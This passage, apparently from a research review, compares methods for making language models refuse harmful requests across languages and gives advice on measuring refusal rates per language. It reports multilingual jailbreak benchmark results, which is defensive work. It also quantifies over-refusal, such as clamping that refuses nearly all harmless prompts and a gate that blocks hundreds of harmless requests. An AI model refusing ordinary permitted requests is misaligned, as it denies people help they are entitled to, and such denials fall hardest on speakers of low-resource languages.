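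Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. In Llama-3-8B, the average share of unsafe or invalid answers on the MultiJail benchmark fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Scores on multilingual knowledge and mathematics tests did not fall. A variant that trains on the teacher's answers left Qwen3-8B at 63.8% in Swahili, but 57.1 points of that were invalid answers and only 6.7 were unsafe. Qwen3 therefore fails in Swahili mostly because it can't write the language well.

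In Qwen3-8B, using Chinese instead of English as the teacher's language worked almost as well, with an average of 10.7% compared with 9.9% for English. This fits the earlier evidence that English is a convenient source but not a required one.

As a baseline, Qin and colleagues applied Wang and colleagues' refusal-direction method to the same models. The average rate of unsafe or invalid answers rose slightly, from 21.7% to 23.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 21.2% to 22.4% in Llama-3-8B. A different layer or strength might have worked better, and Wang and colleagues did not design their experiments to test a defence. Still, a direction that controlled refusals in one experiment did not make the models safer on another benchmark without further tuning.

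Sparse weight editing falls between steering and retraining because it changes a model's weights without a training run. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) locate a small set of "safety neurons" and calculate the weight change directly. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the method reduced successful attacks in tests with eight languages and models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with a negligible effect on reasoning. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* instead adds a term to ordinary safety training to make a model's representations of the same prompt in different languages more nearly parallel. This method needs translated prompts but no answers in the target languages.

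The costs differ in kind, which makes a single ranking misleading:

| Method | Data for the target language | Changes the weights? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | None | No | Can cause refusal of nearly all harmless prompts |
| Few-shot gate | 64 labelled prompts | No | About 1% to 2% slower generation |
| Self-distillation | Translated requests, or none if transfer works | Yes | A training run |
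| Preference training | Pairs of good and bad answers | Yes | A training run and the answer pairs |

Qin and colleagues estimate that generating the answers for preference training in their experiments would cost $1,200, compared with $650 for ordinary fine-tuning and nothing for self-distillation. These figures exclude computing time for training. RefusEU, a dataset for preference training from the Polish research institute NASK, has 34,668 examples in 12 European languages, or about 2,900 per language.

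A developer who can retrain a model and has good translations should probably try self-distillation before steering, since its results in Swahili are much better than any steering result for a Llama model of similar size. The comparison is indirect because the studies use different prompts and measures. Qin and colleagues' main results also omit refusal rates for harmless requests, so they don't show whether the retrained models became too cautious.

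### What to measure in each language

Before steering, a deployer needs the unmodified model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts in the target language. Knowing that a language is low-resource is not enough to predict these rates. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) reports that 22 of 61 tested configurations of closed models were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Severe mistranslations caused some of the largest gaps between languages on individual prompts, so native speakers should check the test prompts. Oppong and colleagues recommend adding to translated benchmarks with requests that people would actually write in that language and harms specific to the place.

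The harmless prompts need as much attention as the harmful ones, and they should include hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used such requests to compare models before and after safety training, and counted how often a judge preferred the answer from the model without it. This happened more often than in English for most of the five other languages tested, and safety training also improved safety less in some of those languages. Steering could add to the disadvantage that users of these languages already face.

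Evaluations should report the two refusal rates separately, because selectivity weights them equally, while real traffic contains unequal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose 1 in 100 Khmer requests to Qwen2.5-7B is harmful, and the rates reported by Aziz and colleagues hold. For every 10,000 requests, the few-shot gate would stop about 43 more harmful answers and refuse about 850 more harmless requests. The 35-point gain in selectivity doesn't show this trade-off, and whether it is acceptable depends on the harm involved.

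Small tests can fail to detect that a model refuses harmless prompts. If it refuses none of 50 harmless prompts, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%. With no refusals in 300 prompts, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

To test the direction itself, the deployer should first check whether its scores separate harmful prompts from hard negatives in the target language, and whether the planned threshold gives acceptable error rates there. The deployer should then steer at several strengths and count how many prompts of each kind the model refuses at each strength. Steering with a random direction of the same length is a useful control, since it shows how many apparent refusals come from disrupting the model.

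People who speak the language should read a sample of the answers and distinguish real refusals from garbled text and replies such as "I don't understand." Automatic judges are not reliable enough to do this alone. In the human audit by Aziz and colleagues, 32 of the 146 answers that GPT-4o-mini labelled as refusals were not refusals. Tests of general ability should use the same steering strength as the deployed system and tasks on which the unsteered model does clearly better than guessing.

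These measurements apply only to the model version tested. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its safety even when the training data is harmless. A team that adapts a model to Hausa therefore needs to repeat the tests afterwards, in other languages as well as Hausa.
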